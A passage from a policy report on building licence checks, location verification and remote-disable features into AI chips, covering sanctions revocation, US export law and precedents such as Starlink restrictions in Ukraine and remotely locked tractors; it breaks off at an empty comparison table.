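Ansari describes a single-purpose design that spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip. Each block stores the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, checks the chip's operating licence and counts down the work the licence allows. When the count reaches zero, the block disables the circuitry it controls. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

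An attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip, whereas flexHEG depends on one processor. But the blocks have no enclosure, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to defend against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or read keys from its power use.

The blocks do only one job, but they give the licence issuer a general power. The issuer could refuse a licence because of a smuggled chip, an unreported training run, an unpaid bill or a diplomatic dispute, without changing the circuit. A circuit that only answers location pings gives its operator much less power, because the chip keeps running whatever the answer.

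| Request | Fixed location check | Fixed licence check | Platform that only reports | Platform that enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Signs replies to pings | Cannot help | Can report only that the chip is in an allowed area | Can also lock the chip elsewhere |
| Limit on training compute | Cannot help | Caps each chip's work, but cannot tell which model the work was for | Reports a model's total | Stops the run at the limit |
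| Licence check | Cannot help | Stops the chip when the licence runs out | Reports whether the chip has a licence, but lets it run without one | Can require a licence for all work or only for large training runs |
| A rule nobody has thought of | Cannot help | Works only if the issuer checks compliance some other way and withholds licences | Can report compliance after an update, if the processor can observe it | Can enforce the rule after an update, on the same condition |

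The condition in the last row is serious. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The calculation is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, so no update could let the chip distinguish the two uses.

Some new rules would also need more data than the devices can handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full description of one chip's operations would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte every second, too much for each device to store a copy. Their method for counting operations avoids this by keeping only one running total per chip. A rule about how a developer trained a model might need more data than that.

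Today's AI chips are closer to platforms than to single-purpose devices. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each chip. Some of these cores belong to a processor that can access the rest of the chip, and Nvidia can change that processor's firmware. If Nvidia delivers a location check as software, as it does with Fleet Intelligence, the chip can still be used for other purposes later. Restricting the chip to location checks would require new hardware.

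### Why the hardware might have to come first

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new silicon would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over, which is the sum of two delays. Chipmakers would need 1 to 4 years to add a feature to all the leading designs. After launch, the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, according to Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's past generations. The design time is a rough guess, and the replacement time would lengthen if chip sales grew more slowly, since old chips would remain a large share of the total for longer.

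If governments signed a treaty in December 2028 and only then asked chipmakers to start work on a new feature, chips with that feature would become dominant between about August 2032 and late 2036. Ansari warns that if such hardware takes too long to develop, chipmaking may have spread too widely for governments to mandate it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips without the feature would keep running for years afterwards.

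O'Gara and colleagues conclude that hardware research can't wait for policy. They accept that nobody can foresee all the uses governments will want, or know whether those uses will be desirable. But a government that discovers a need in 2030 can't have new hardware in 2031, so they want researchers to build optional tools now. They prefer flexible tools because these would suit more possible futures.

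Fixed limits also go out of date. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest runs would be about 170 times larger after 3.7 years, so engineers who built a limit into a chip today would have to guess what number would be right by then.

A limit on communication between chips has the same problem. One proposal, from a BIS request for comment, would hold chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, so that nobody could combine many groups into a training cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing such limits, along with operating licences, in parallel with flexHEG. But Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundred times less bandwidth between chips. A limit fixed in silicon could be useless by the time most chips had it, but a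 programmable one could be tightened.

This is a good argument for putting in early the parts that nobody can add later, such as protected key storage, a reliable clock and a processor in the data path, but a weaker one for a complete flexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne think firmware updates or add-on hardware could arrive in 2 to 4 years if they prove easy to fit to existing machines, so a government that waited would still have some of the choices.

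The option to reprogram chips is also worth most to whoever can use it. When a government can sign updates that a data centre owner in Malaysia has to accept, programmable chips give the government more choices and leave the owner with fewer.

### What generality costs

A platform has many more parts that can go wrong than a single-purpose mechanism. Ansari cites an IAPS estimate that a software location system using several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for an outside team to develop a working flexHEG. Their estimate includes 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and about 20 more to create a language for describing what chips are computing and a system for checking those descriptions.

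The flexHEG designers want to publish the processor's design so that anyone can audit it. This is realistic because the processor would be far simpler than an AI chip and need not contain trade secrets. But auditors would have to examine every new ruleset as well as the original device. Publication would also weaken some checks, because software that detects forbidden work from patterns in memory use or power draw is much easier to fool once a cheat knows which patterns it uses.

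If every country's chips obey the same ruleset, one flaw can be disastrous. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign the update that would fix the flaw, leaving its rivals bound by limits it has escaped. They think even the possibility of this could make an agreement to share a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

Fixed logic has a similar problem because nobody can repair it. The licence blocks check a type of signature that a large quantum computer could forge. If one did, engineers could switch a programmable device to a new type of signature, provided its hardware allowed it, but the blocks would accept forged licences until someone replaced the chips.

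The hardest thing to promise credibly about a platform is how it will be used in the future. David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, wanted the first ruleset to restrict all later ones, so that no update could ever make chips report back to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would need a precise language for rules and exact definitions of "backdoor" and "kill switch" in that language. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that enforced the restrictions and could never be updated, so any mistake in it would be permanent. The governments with the power to set the rules also might not agree to limit that power.

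A buyer can be sure that a single-purpose circuit for signing location replies won't start limiting training runs, because it can't do anything else. But Nvidia could still add that limit through the rest of the chip's firmware.

### Platforms that report but do not enforce

An intermediate design is a platform that can be updated to report on new questions but cannot stop the chip. The same report argues that, without enforcement, flexHEG would not give states "any coercive power that they did not already have". The owner would know what the chip's reports contained and could refuse to send them. The owner could also choose whether to install updates, because each of the chip's reports would list the rules it had checked, and a verifier could reject those based on old rules.

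A cloud company might still have little choice but to report if a government made reports a condition of buying more chips, and the more detailed the reports could be, the more the government could demand. Reporting also does not stop an owner who doesn't care about the consequences of refusing. A smuggler can keep using a chip without sending any reports.

For rival states, though, reports may be a better basis for an agreement than enforced rules. Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a model in which each of two states can keep the agreement or break it and race for dominance. In a simplified version, the status quo is worth 1, winning the race 1.5 and losing it 0. If the first state to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe instead, breaking it is worth

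0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.1 × *C* ≈ 1.01 + 0.1 × *C*,

where *C* is the value of the catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is better if *C* is below about −0.13, that is, if catastrophe is even slightly worse than losing.

The answer depends on how much a state gains by breaking the agreement first. With reports alone, the rival can drop its own limits as soon as it detects the cheating. With enforced rules, the rival's chips stay restricted until its engineers find a way around the restrictions. If that delay raised the cheater's chance of winning to 85%, *C* would have to be below about −1.5 to deter cheating. Aarne and Petrie see an exception if breaking the rules for only a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, because a response would then come too late. In April 2025 they did not think such an advantage was plausible.

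A later update could turn a platform that only reports into one that enforces. A guarantee processor in the data path gives the best evidence because little can get past it, but from the same position it can also cut the chip off. A sensor that only reads the chip's power use can't do that, but it also provides less evidence. Engineers who want strong evidence from a device that can never enforce would have to find a way to get that evidence without giving the device the ability to cut the chip off.

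A company or state could also lock its own chips to a set of rules for, say, six months, in a way it could not undo and others could verify. If two parties did this and promised to renew two months before expiry, a missed renewal would give the other party two months' warning.

### Which build suits which beliefs

Someone who expects dangerous AI before about 2030 would do better to rely on firmware for existing chips, add-on enclosures and inspectors than on new silicon of either kind. Someone who expects to need governance mechanisms in the mid-2030s has the strongest reason to start on a general platform now. If the need is further off, rival governments would have time to design a platform together, which would give them more reason to trust it.

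Beliefs about institutions matter at least as much. An enforcing platform makes sense for someone who thinks that several governments can share control of it and that the main danger comes from people whom punishment won't deter. Someone who expects one government or company to keep control should prefer a narrow location check, or a platform that physically cannot stop the chip. Both would be less useful in an emergency but much harder to turn against the chip's owner.

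Export control doesn't need a general-purpose platform. BIS wants to know whether a chip has gone to China, and pinging the chip is usually enough to find out. If Commerce required a platform that can enforce rules just to stop smuggling, the power to add new rules would exist years before any international body could share it.

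## Sanctions enforcement and revocation after sale

An operating licence can become a sanctions tool without any update to the chip, because the issuer only has to refuse renewal for a new reason. Suppose a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, buys its chips legally, keeps them at the approved address and passes every audit. The US government then sanctions it because its parent company sold drone parts to Russia. The issuer can stop the company's chips by letting their licences expire.

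CNAS had narrower cases in mind, such as an owner who had acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. In those cases the owner's wrongdoing involves the chips, whereas sanctions often punish unrelated conduct.

### How a chip runs out of permission

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simpler of two licensing designs published by James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports. The regulator signs a file that grants the chip a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The chip checks for a valid, unused file whenever it starts up or uses up its allowance, and permanently records the file's number before it starts work. If there is no such file, the chip sends an error message and does not compute.

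Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use them up in just under a week. A 90-day licence would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles. The owner can't save cycles for later by switching the chip off, because the chip loses any unused cycles when it loses power.

An owner who expects sanctions has a reason to hoard licences. Four spare 90-day licences would keep a chip running for about a year after the issuer first refuses a new one. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators demand a signed attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

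*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip design with thousands of security blocks that makes licences harder to hoard. Each block generates a random number, the owner passes the numbers to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence that is valid only for those numbers. Nobody can stockpile licences for numbers that the chip hasn't generated yet. The chip's usage allowance also starts at zero every time it powers up, so a sanctioned owner would lose the use of any chip that restarted.

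### Lapse, shutdown order or region lock

An issuer could send a chip a signed order to stop. The order takes seconds to reach a chip that is online and set to receive it, but a sanctioned owner can block it with a firewall. Petrie argues that chips need expiring permissions because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

The damage from a stolen key also depends on what the key controls. A thief with the key for shutdown orders could stop every chip that was listening, which is why Nvidia calls kill switches a gift to hackers, while a thief with the licence key could only keep chips running that ought to stop. Losing the licence key would be worse than having it stolen. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would never run again, and suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places and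 using different keys for different batches of chips.

A region lock stops a chip from working if it can't prove it is in a permitted area. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a rule that would reward chipmakers for features that sharply slow a chip down, especially if someone moves it to a prohibited destination. Such features go well beyond location pings. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for pings, stresses that a chip with them would keep working normally even after someone moved it.

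A region lock wouldn't stop the Johor company, because its chips haven't moved. The issuer could remove Johor from the permitted area, but pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and central Singapore is about 15 miles from Johor Bahru. A lock meant to stop one company's data centre could also stop chips belonging to dozens of others in two countries. A region lock would suit an embargo on a whole country much better, though it would also stop any American cloud company operating there.

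| | Lapsed licence | Shutdown order | Region lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips stop | Those recorded under the owner's name | Those that receive the order | All those in the area |
| Works on a disconnected chip | Yes | No | Yes, if the chip needs regular proof of its location |
| Delay | Until the allowance runs out | Seconds | Until the next location check |
| What the issuer must know | Who owns each chip now | Who owns each chip, and how to reach it | Where each chip is |

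Selective revocation therefore depends on an accurate chip registry. If the Johor company had resold 3,000 chips to a local university and nobody had updated the record, the university's chips would stop working along with the company's. The company could also transfer its chips on paper to an affiliate the day after the sanctions, so the issuer would have to decide which transfers were genuine.

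### Ten thousand chips on 90-day licences

Suppose the Johor company owns 10,000 H100s and renews all their licences on day 0. The US government sanctions it on day 30, and the issuer refuses the next renewal. The chips run normally until day 90 and then stop.

That leaves the company 60 days of computing. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, five times the EU's training threshold, and they would pass the threshold even at a third of that speed. The company's engineers also have 60 days to attack the licence check. With no supplier relationship left to protect, the company has little to lose by trying and about $300 million worth of chips to save. Petrie thinks physical attacks on the firmware design might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips, but the equipment might be worth buying to save chips of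 that value.

If the company had spread its renewals evenly over the 90 days, about 111 chips would stop each day from day 30, and the last would stop on day 120. The company would get about a quarter less total work from them. Under Petrie's later design, restarts would reduce that work further. If 1% of the chips had to restart each day, about 45% would have stopped by day 90, even if their licences ran until then.

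Shorter licences let sanctions take effect sooner, but they also make mistakes more disruptive. Suppose the government had confused the company with another of a similar name and taken 14 days to correct the error. The table shows what happens with different licence lengths if the company renews the licences for all its chips at the same time. The last column instead assumes evenly spread renewals and a three-day breakdown at the issuer.

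| Licence length | Day the chips stop | Days of work after the sanctions | Days idle because of the mistake | Chips stopped by a three-day breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31 | 1 | 13 | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 35 | 5 | 9 | About 4,300 |
| 90 days | 90 | 60 | 0 | About 330 |
| 365 days | 365 | 335 | 0 | About 80 |

With weekly licences, the company would lose nine days of work on 10,000 chips, worth about $4.3 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. With 90-day licences it would lose nothing, because the government would have corrected the mistake before any licence ran out.

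Renewing early doesn't remove the trade-off. If the issuer topped every chip up to 14 days each night, an outage of up to two weeks would do no harm, but a sanctioned owner would also get two more weeks of use. The chip can't distinguish a refused renewal from a broken connection, so it keeps running for the same time in either case. Petrie recommends licences that last at least a few days, so that during an outage the issuer can send new ones by satellite or have someone carry them in on a storage device. The shortest sensible licence therefore lasts about as long as the slowest backup route takes to deliver a new one.

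The hardware may also limit how many licences a chip can use. Petrie's firmware design could record used licences by permanently blowing fuses in the chip, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last almost 25 years with 90-day licences, less than two years with weekly ones and just over three months with daily ones.

### Customers who share the machines

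A cloud company's chips mostly run its customers' workloads. Suppose the Johor company rents out 6,000 of its 10,000 chips, some of them to a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur. Under 90-day licences, the hospitals lose their computing on day 90 along with the sanctioned owner, which gives them two months to find another supplier. Weekly licences would give them five days.

The issuer could spare the tenants by renewing 6,000 licences and letting 4,000 lapse. But the owner would still collect the rent, and it could move its own work onto the 6,000 chips, because the licence doesn't restrict whose jobs a chip runs. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved workloads. That would let the issuer protect the hospitals, but it would also give the issuer a say over what each hospital computes.

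Revocation is harder when the sanctioned party rents the chip instead of owning it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. If Washington sanctions the contractor, disabling the chip also punishes the innocent owner and every other tenant. The cloud company can instead close the contractor's account, provided it knows who the customer really is.

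### What US law already reaches

American officials have considerable power over goods that have left the country, but almost none of it lets them shut down a machine. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not trade with or provide services to. BIS keeps the Entity List of parties that need an export licence to receive American-controlled goods, software or technology.

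If the Johor company joined either list, Nvidia would generally have to stop supplying it with chips, spare parts and software updates without government permission. The 10,000 chips would keep running but slowly lose value as parts failed and security flaws went unpatched. When BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it let American suppliers keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones for an initial 90 days, and Huawei's installed equipment kept working throughout.

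One US export rule, General Prohibition Ten, does apply to equipment already in place. It bars people from using, servicing or reselling an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. Someone who knowingly runs a smuggled Nvidia chip is breaking American law, even abroad. But the Johor company bought its chips legally, so later sanctions wouldn't by themselves make it illegal to use them. The rule also relies on fear of punishment, and a smuggler's customer in China may have little.

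Operating licences would change this, perhaps without any new sanctions law. In December 2024 BIS clarified that a software key that unlocks hardware, or renews permission to use it, falls under the same export controls as the hardware. Renewing the Johor company's licences would probably count as a new export and, if OFAC had listed the company, probably also as a service. An American issuer would then have to stop renewing as soon as the sanctions took effect. The chips would shut off without a separate decision in Washington, unless an official granted an exemption.

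The law is less useful for getting firmware with the licence check onto chips that are already abroad. Petrie proposes that governments compel owners to install it if they can. Otherwise, BIS could make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. Neither incentive would work on a company under sanctions, which has already lost its future purchases and probably its warranty, so the government would have to get the firmware installed while relations were still good.

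### Proposals to stop unlicensed chips

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted more than tracking. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules. One would require a way to track chips, and the other would stop them from booting without a proper export licence, which he acknowledged would be more technically complex (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, Reuters, 2025). Ten days later, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which required location verification (*U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, Reuters, 2025).

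Foster intended the boot check for smuggled chips, but it could easily be used to enforce licence revocations too. BIS can suspend or revoke an export licence after granting it, which today mainly affects goods that haven't shipped. If chips needed a valid licence to start, revoking it would also stop those delivered years earlier from starting. The effect would be uneven, because the check doesn't stop a chip that is already running, and a data centre may go months without restarting some of its machines. Petrie's designs avoid this problem by counting down while the chip runs.

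CNAS wanted firmware licences tied to the terms of the export permission as an early step, for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. Later, every high-end data centre chip would have a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its operating licence are up to date. Either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the licence. Petrie would not leave licensing decisions to chipmakers, which might approve too many licences to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. Under sanctions, chipmakers could easily refuse too many instead, because a company that faces heavy fines for serving a listed buyer has good reason to refuse anyone with a similar name.

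Congress has not required kill switches, geofencing or region locks on chips. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the June draft for the House defence bill, keeps a clause covering all three, which neither orders Commerce to require them nor forbids it from doing so. CSIS described the 2025 draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but the June draft contains no such ban. It also preserves all of the government's other enforcement powers.

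The same draft mostly concerns countries. It defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names, so a sanctioned company in Malaysia would not meet the definition. But Commerce could vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party" and keep a record of each chip's current user, which it would need for selective revocation. Within two years, Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. An operating licence would fit that description, and Commerce could then require one on later exports if it found this appropriate.

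### A substitute for bans, or a new dependence

One argument for revocation is that current export controls are blunt. Burga points out that an export ban does nothing to make a chip less useful once someone has smuggled it, so BIS has to restrict sales to every country that smugglers might pass through. O'Gara and colleagues think that if regulators could locate chips and deactivate them in forbidden countries, companies could keep selling to those transit countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the more modest claim that firmware licences would supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

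Under rules that BIS issued in January 2025, and announced in May that it would rescind, a company in a partly restricted country could buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, unless the chips had approved security features that let BIS locate them, slow them down or both. Burga would not offer the higher limit to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the features.

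The buyer depends on licence renewals long after it has bought the chips. The Johor company pays about $300 million for 10,000 chips and, on 90-day licences, needs about 20 renewals over five years. At least one US presidential election will fall in that time, so the administration that refuses a renewal may not be the one that approved the sale. CSIS cites the F-35 fighter jet as a warning. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from purchases or reconsidered them, partly because of cost and partly because of worries about American control through the aircraft's software. CSIS expects similar worries to help chipmakers in Europe and Israel, whose products might look more neutral.

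Revocation would also work best against compliant customers. A government could easily disable the chips of a company that installs every update and reports its ownership honestly, but a smuggler hides the chips and attacks the firmware. A system bought to catch smugglers could end up working much better against foreign companies that had followed the rules.

Whether a buyer should accept revocable chips depends on what it could buy otherwise. For a company facing a ban, a chip that Washington can disable is better than no chip. A company that can already buy freely would take on a new risk and get nothing for it, unless Washington loosened some other restriction in return. Huizenga's draft would require Commerce to report any recommendations for more flexible export rules on chips with security mechanisms, but not to relax any rules.

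## Exported equipment that was disabled or restricted from afar

Buyers of other equipment already depend on suppliers in the way that worries chip buyers. Suppliers have locked tractors and cut off satellite terminals that were already in use, and for years the US government deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate. The evidence for such episodes ranges from official statements to rumours, such as those about fighter jets.

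### Stolen tractors in Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a farm equipment dealership, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS located them near the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

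Most of this account comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol. The German broadcaster DW reported that Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the stolen equipment, supported the main point by saying that the machines had a remote lock. According to the Washington Times (2022), the dealership shut them down. No government seems to have been involved.

Manufacturers fit these locks to deter theft, and they served the same purpose here, though against an army instead of a rural thief. According to CNN's contact, the thieves found consultants in Russia who tried to get around the lock, and the thieves could still have sold the machines for parts. DW reports that some American farmers used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software just to escape the company's restrictions on repairs, and that critics of those restrictions fear Deere could disable a machine for any reason.

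According to John Deere, the company responded to the war by suspending shipments to Russia and, in November 2022, letting its dealership contracts there lapse. Those steps affected future sales and support but not the machines Russian farmers already owned.

### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives the company much finer control than a tractor lock does. Its terminals don't work without the satellites, and SpaceX can switch coverage on or off by area.

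In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage turned off during the attack, then withdrew the claim, according to Darcy's CNN article *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*. In the corrected version, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast and refused Ukraine's request to turn it on. Musk says Starlink was never active there. Whether the corrected version or Musk's is right, a company executive decided where Ukraine's forces could use the service.

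A more serious allegation concerns the Kherson region, which Ukraine was trying to retake that same month. Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2025). A Ukrainian military official said the outage ruined an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine later recaptured. The three sources believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

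Fortune (2023) reported that US senators asked why Musk, rather than a government official, was deciding when Ukraine could use Starlink. By then the Pentagon had signed a contract with SpaceX for coverage in Ukraine.

In February 2026 SpaceX used its control on Ukraine's behalf. Russian forces had been importing Starlink terminals through third countries and registering them to front men, much as smugglers do with AI chips, and by the end of 2025 they were attaching some to attack drones. Ukraine's cabinet ordered a whitelist of approved terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026) reports that SpaceX then began shutting off terminals in Ukraine that weren't registered with the Ukrainian authorities or that moved faster than 90 km per hour.

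The whitelist is the closest precedent for using a chip registry and operating licences against smuggled chips, and it seems to have worked. The Insider's *No connection* reports that it disrupted Russian units and that Ukraine then launched its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, retaking more than 200 square kilometres. How much the whitelist contributed to that gain is unclear. Kolomychenko expected it to slow Russian units down without breaking their command system. Russian troops also looked for workarounds, such as recruiting Ukrainians to register contraband terminals, and the investigator Ruslan Leviev thought they might be able to change terminals' serial numbers. Chip smugglers could try similar methods to get around a registry.

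In October 2026, a speed limit also affected Ukraine's own drones. The February limit had spared Ukraine's military terminals because they could use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On 14 October, during a dispute between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, Ukrainian commanders reported that Starshield terminals were losing their connection above 160 km per hour. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km per hour the next day and then rose again. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that terminals were working at up to 160 km per hour. The limits disrupted attack missions and the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses for air defence. At the time, Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian oil refineries, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for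 Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

Accounts conflict over who gave the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior US official denied that Trump had asked for it, and the White House described a "technical malfunction". Musk said the US authorities own and control Starshield (Meduza, *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk himself had given the order. On 24 October Musk said Ukraine had broken the terms of use by guiding strike drones with Starlink, and that a loophole in the rules had recently been closed.

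The Pentagon contract partly addressed the senators' complaint that a businessman was making military decisions, but Ukraine still had no say over the limits. It could not tell whether the businessman or the Pentagon had cut off its drones, so it did not know whom to persuade.

Ukraine and its allies began looking for other suppliers, but they have few options. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, while its nearest rival, the French company Eutelsat, has just over 600. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) doubted that Eutelsat's network suited frontline use, and the EU's planned system is years away. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia have agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry to study a sovereign network, with the first satellites due in 2028 (InternetUA, *Starlink Маска втрачає монополію*, 2026, summarising Novelly and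 Demarest, *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives*, 2026). A SpaceX rocket launched the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian communications network on 1 October (Averre, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, 2026).

Eutelsat's chief executive has made governance a selling point, saying that the board, not one person, would decide whether to cut off a country. Ordinary customers seem less worried, since Starlink grew from more than six million customers in June 2025 to more than 12 million by the summer of 2026.

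### Microsoft accounts and sanctions

Any company that sells online software can suspend a customer's account, for example for not paying. In 2025, sanctions gave Microsoft another reason to do so.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC.

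Both versions could be true, since one man could lose his account while the court kept its contract. Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether its own staff or the court's disconnected him. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that the company planned to leave such decisions to customers in future. University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) reports that the court nevertheless chose in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source alternative, amid growing concern about further American sanctions.

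The facts are clearer in the case of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended its services, including Outlook and Teams. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, Nayara called the suspension unjustified under Indian or US law, sued in the Delhi High Court and turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email in the meantime.

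The court issued a notice, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reports. The judges allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was committed to all its customers in India and worldwide and was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara had to cut output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

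An Indian company therefore lost services from an American supplier because of a European decision, and got them back with the help of an Indian court. This is encouraging for a chip owner in Malaysia, provided the licence issuer has enough business there to have reason to obey a Malaysian court. But an American issuer bound by American sanctions might not be free to restore services, as Microsoft was.

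In September 2025 Microsoft also disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in the Guardian. No sanctions were involved. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers.

### GPS and HIMARS

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the US government openly made the public GPS signal less accurate for national security reasons. The policy affected everyone who used that signal, both allies and enemies.

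On 1 May 2000, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the United States would stop degrading the civilian GPS signal at midnight, letting civilian users fix their position up to ten times more accurately. But the satellites could still degrade the signal, and civilian users abroad continued to worry that a later president might order it. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the feature. According to the official GPS website's page *Selective Availability*, this will make the 2000 decision permanent.

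The other American case is less certain. In late 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they couldn't fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 186 miles. By then the US had supplied 20 launchers, along with rockets that reach 50 miles, according to The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine*. American officials feared that Ukraine would use the longer-range missile to hit targets deep inside Russia, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*. Defence officials declined to tell Task & Purpose whether they had altered the launchers or whether such a change was possible.

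If the report is right, the Pentagon made the change before delivery and needed no remote command. A limit like that can't be tightened during a battle, as Starshield's was, or easily relaxed when policy changes. American policy on strikes into Russia did change in 2024, according to The Conversation.

### Reported abilities and rumours

ASML and TSMC can disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. Nobody has used this capability. ASML assured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely when they asked about the threat, and the Netherlands has run simulations of an invasion, the Bangkok Post reported. TSMC owns the machines and is reportedly part of the plan, so the arrangement resembles the tractor lock more than a sanction, in that it would stop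 whoever seized the machines from using them.

A rumour that the United States can switch off its allies' F-35 fighter jets spread widely in early 2025. Nobody has produced evidence of such a switch, and the US office that runs the programme has denied that there is one. The jets do depend on American spare parts and software updates, so Washington could make them steadily less useful by withholding both. A real dependence like this can help a false rumour about a kill switch spread. Chinese officials raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, and a seller's denial persuades few people who already distrust the seller.

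### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the F-35, since there is no known event to compare.

| Case | Evidence | Original purpose | Later use | Who decided | What customers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
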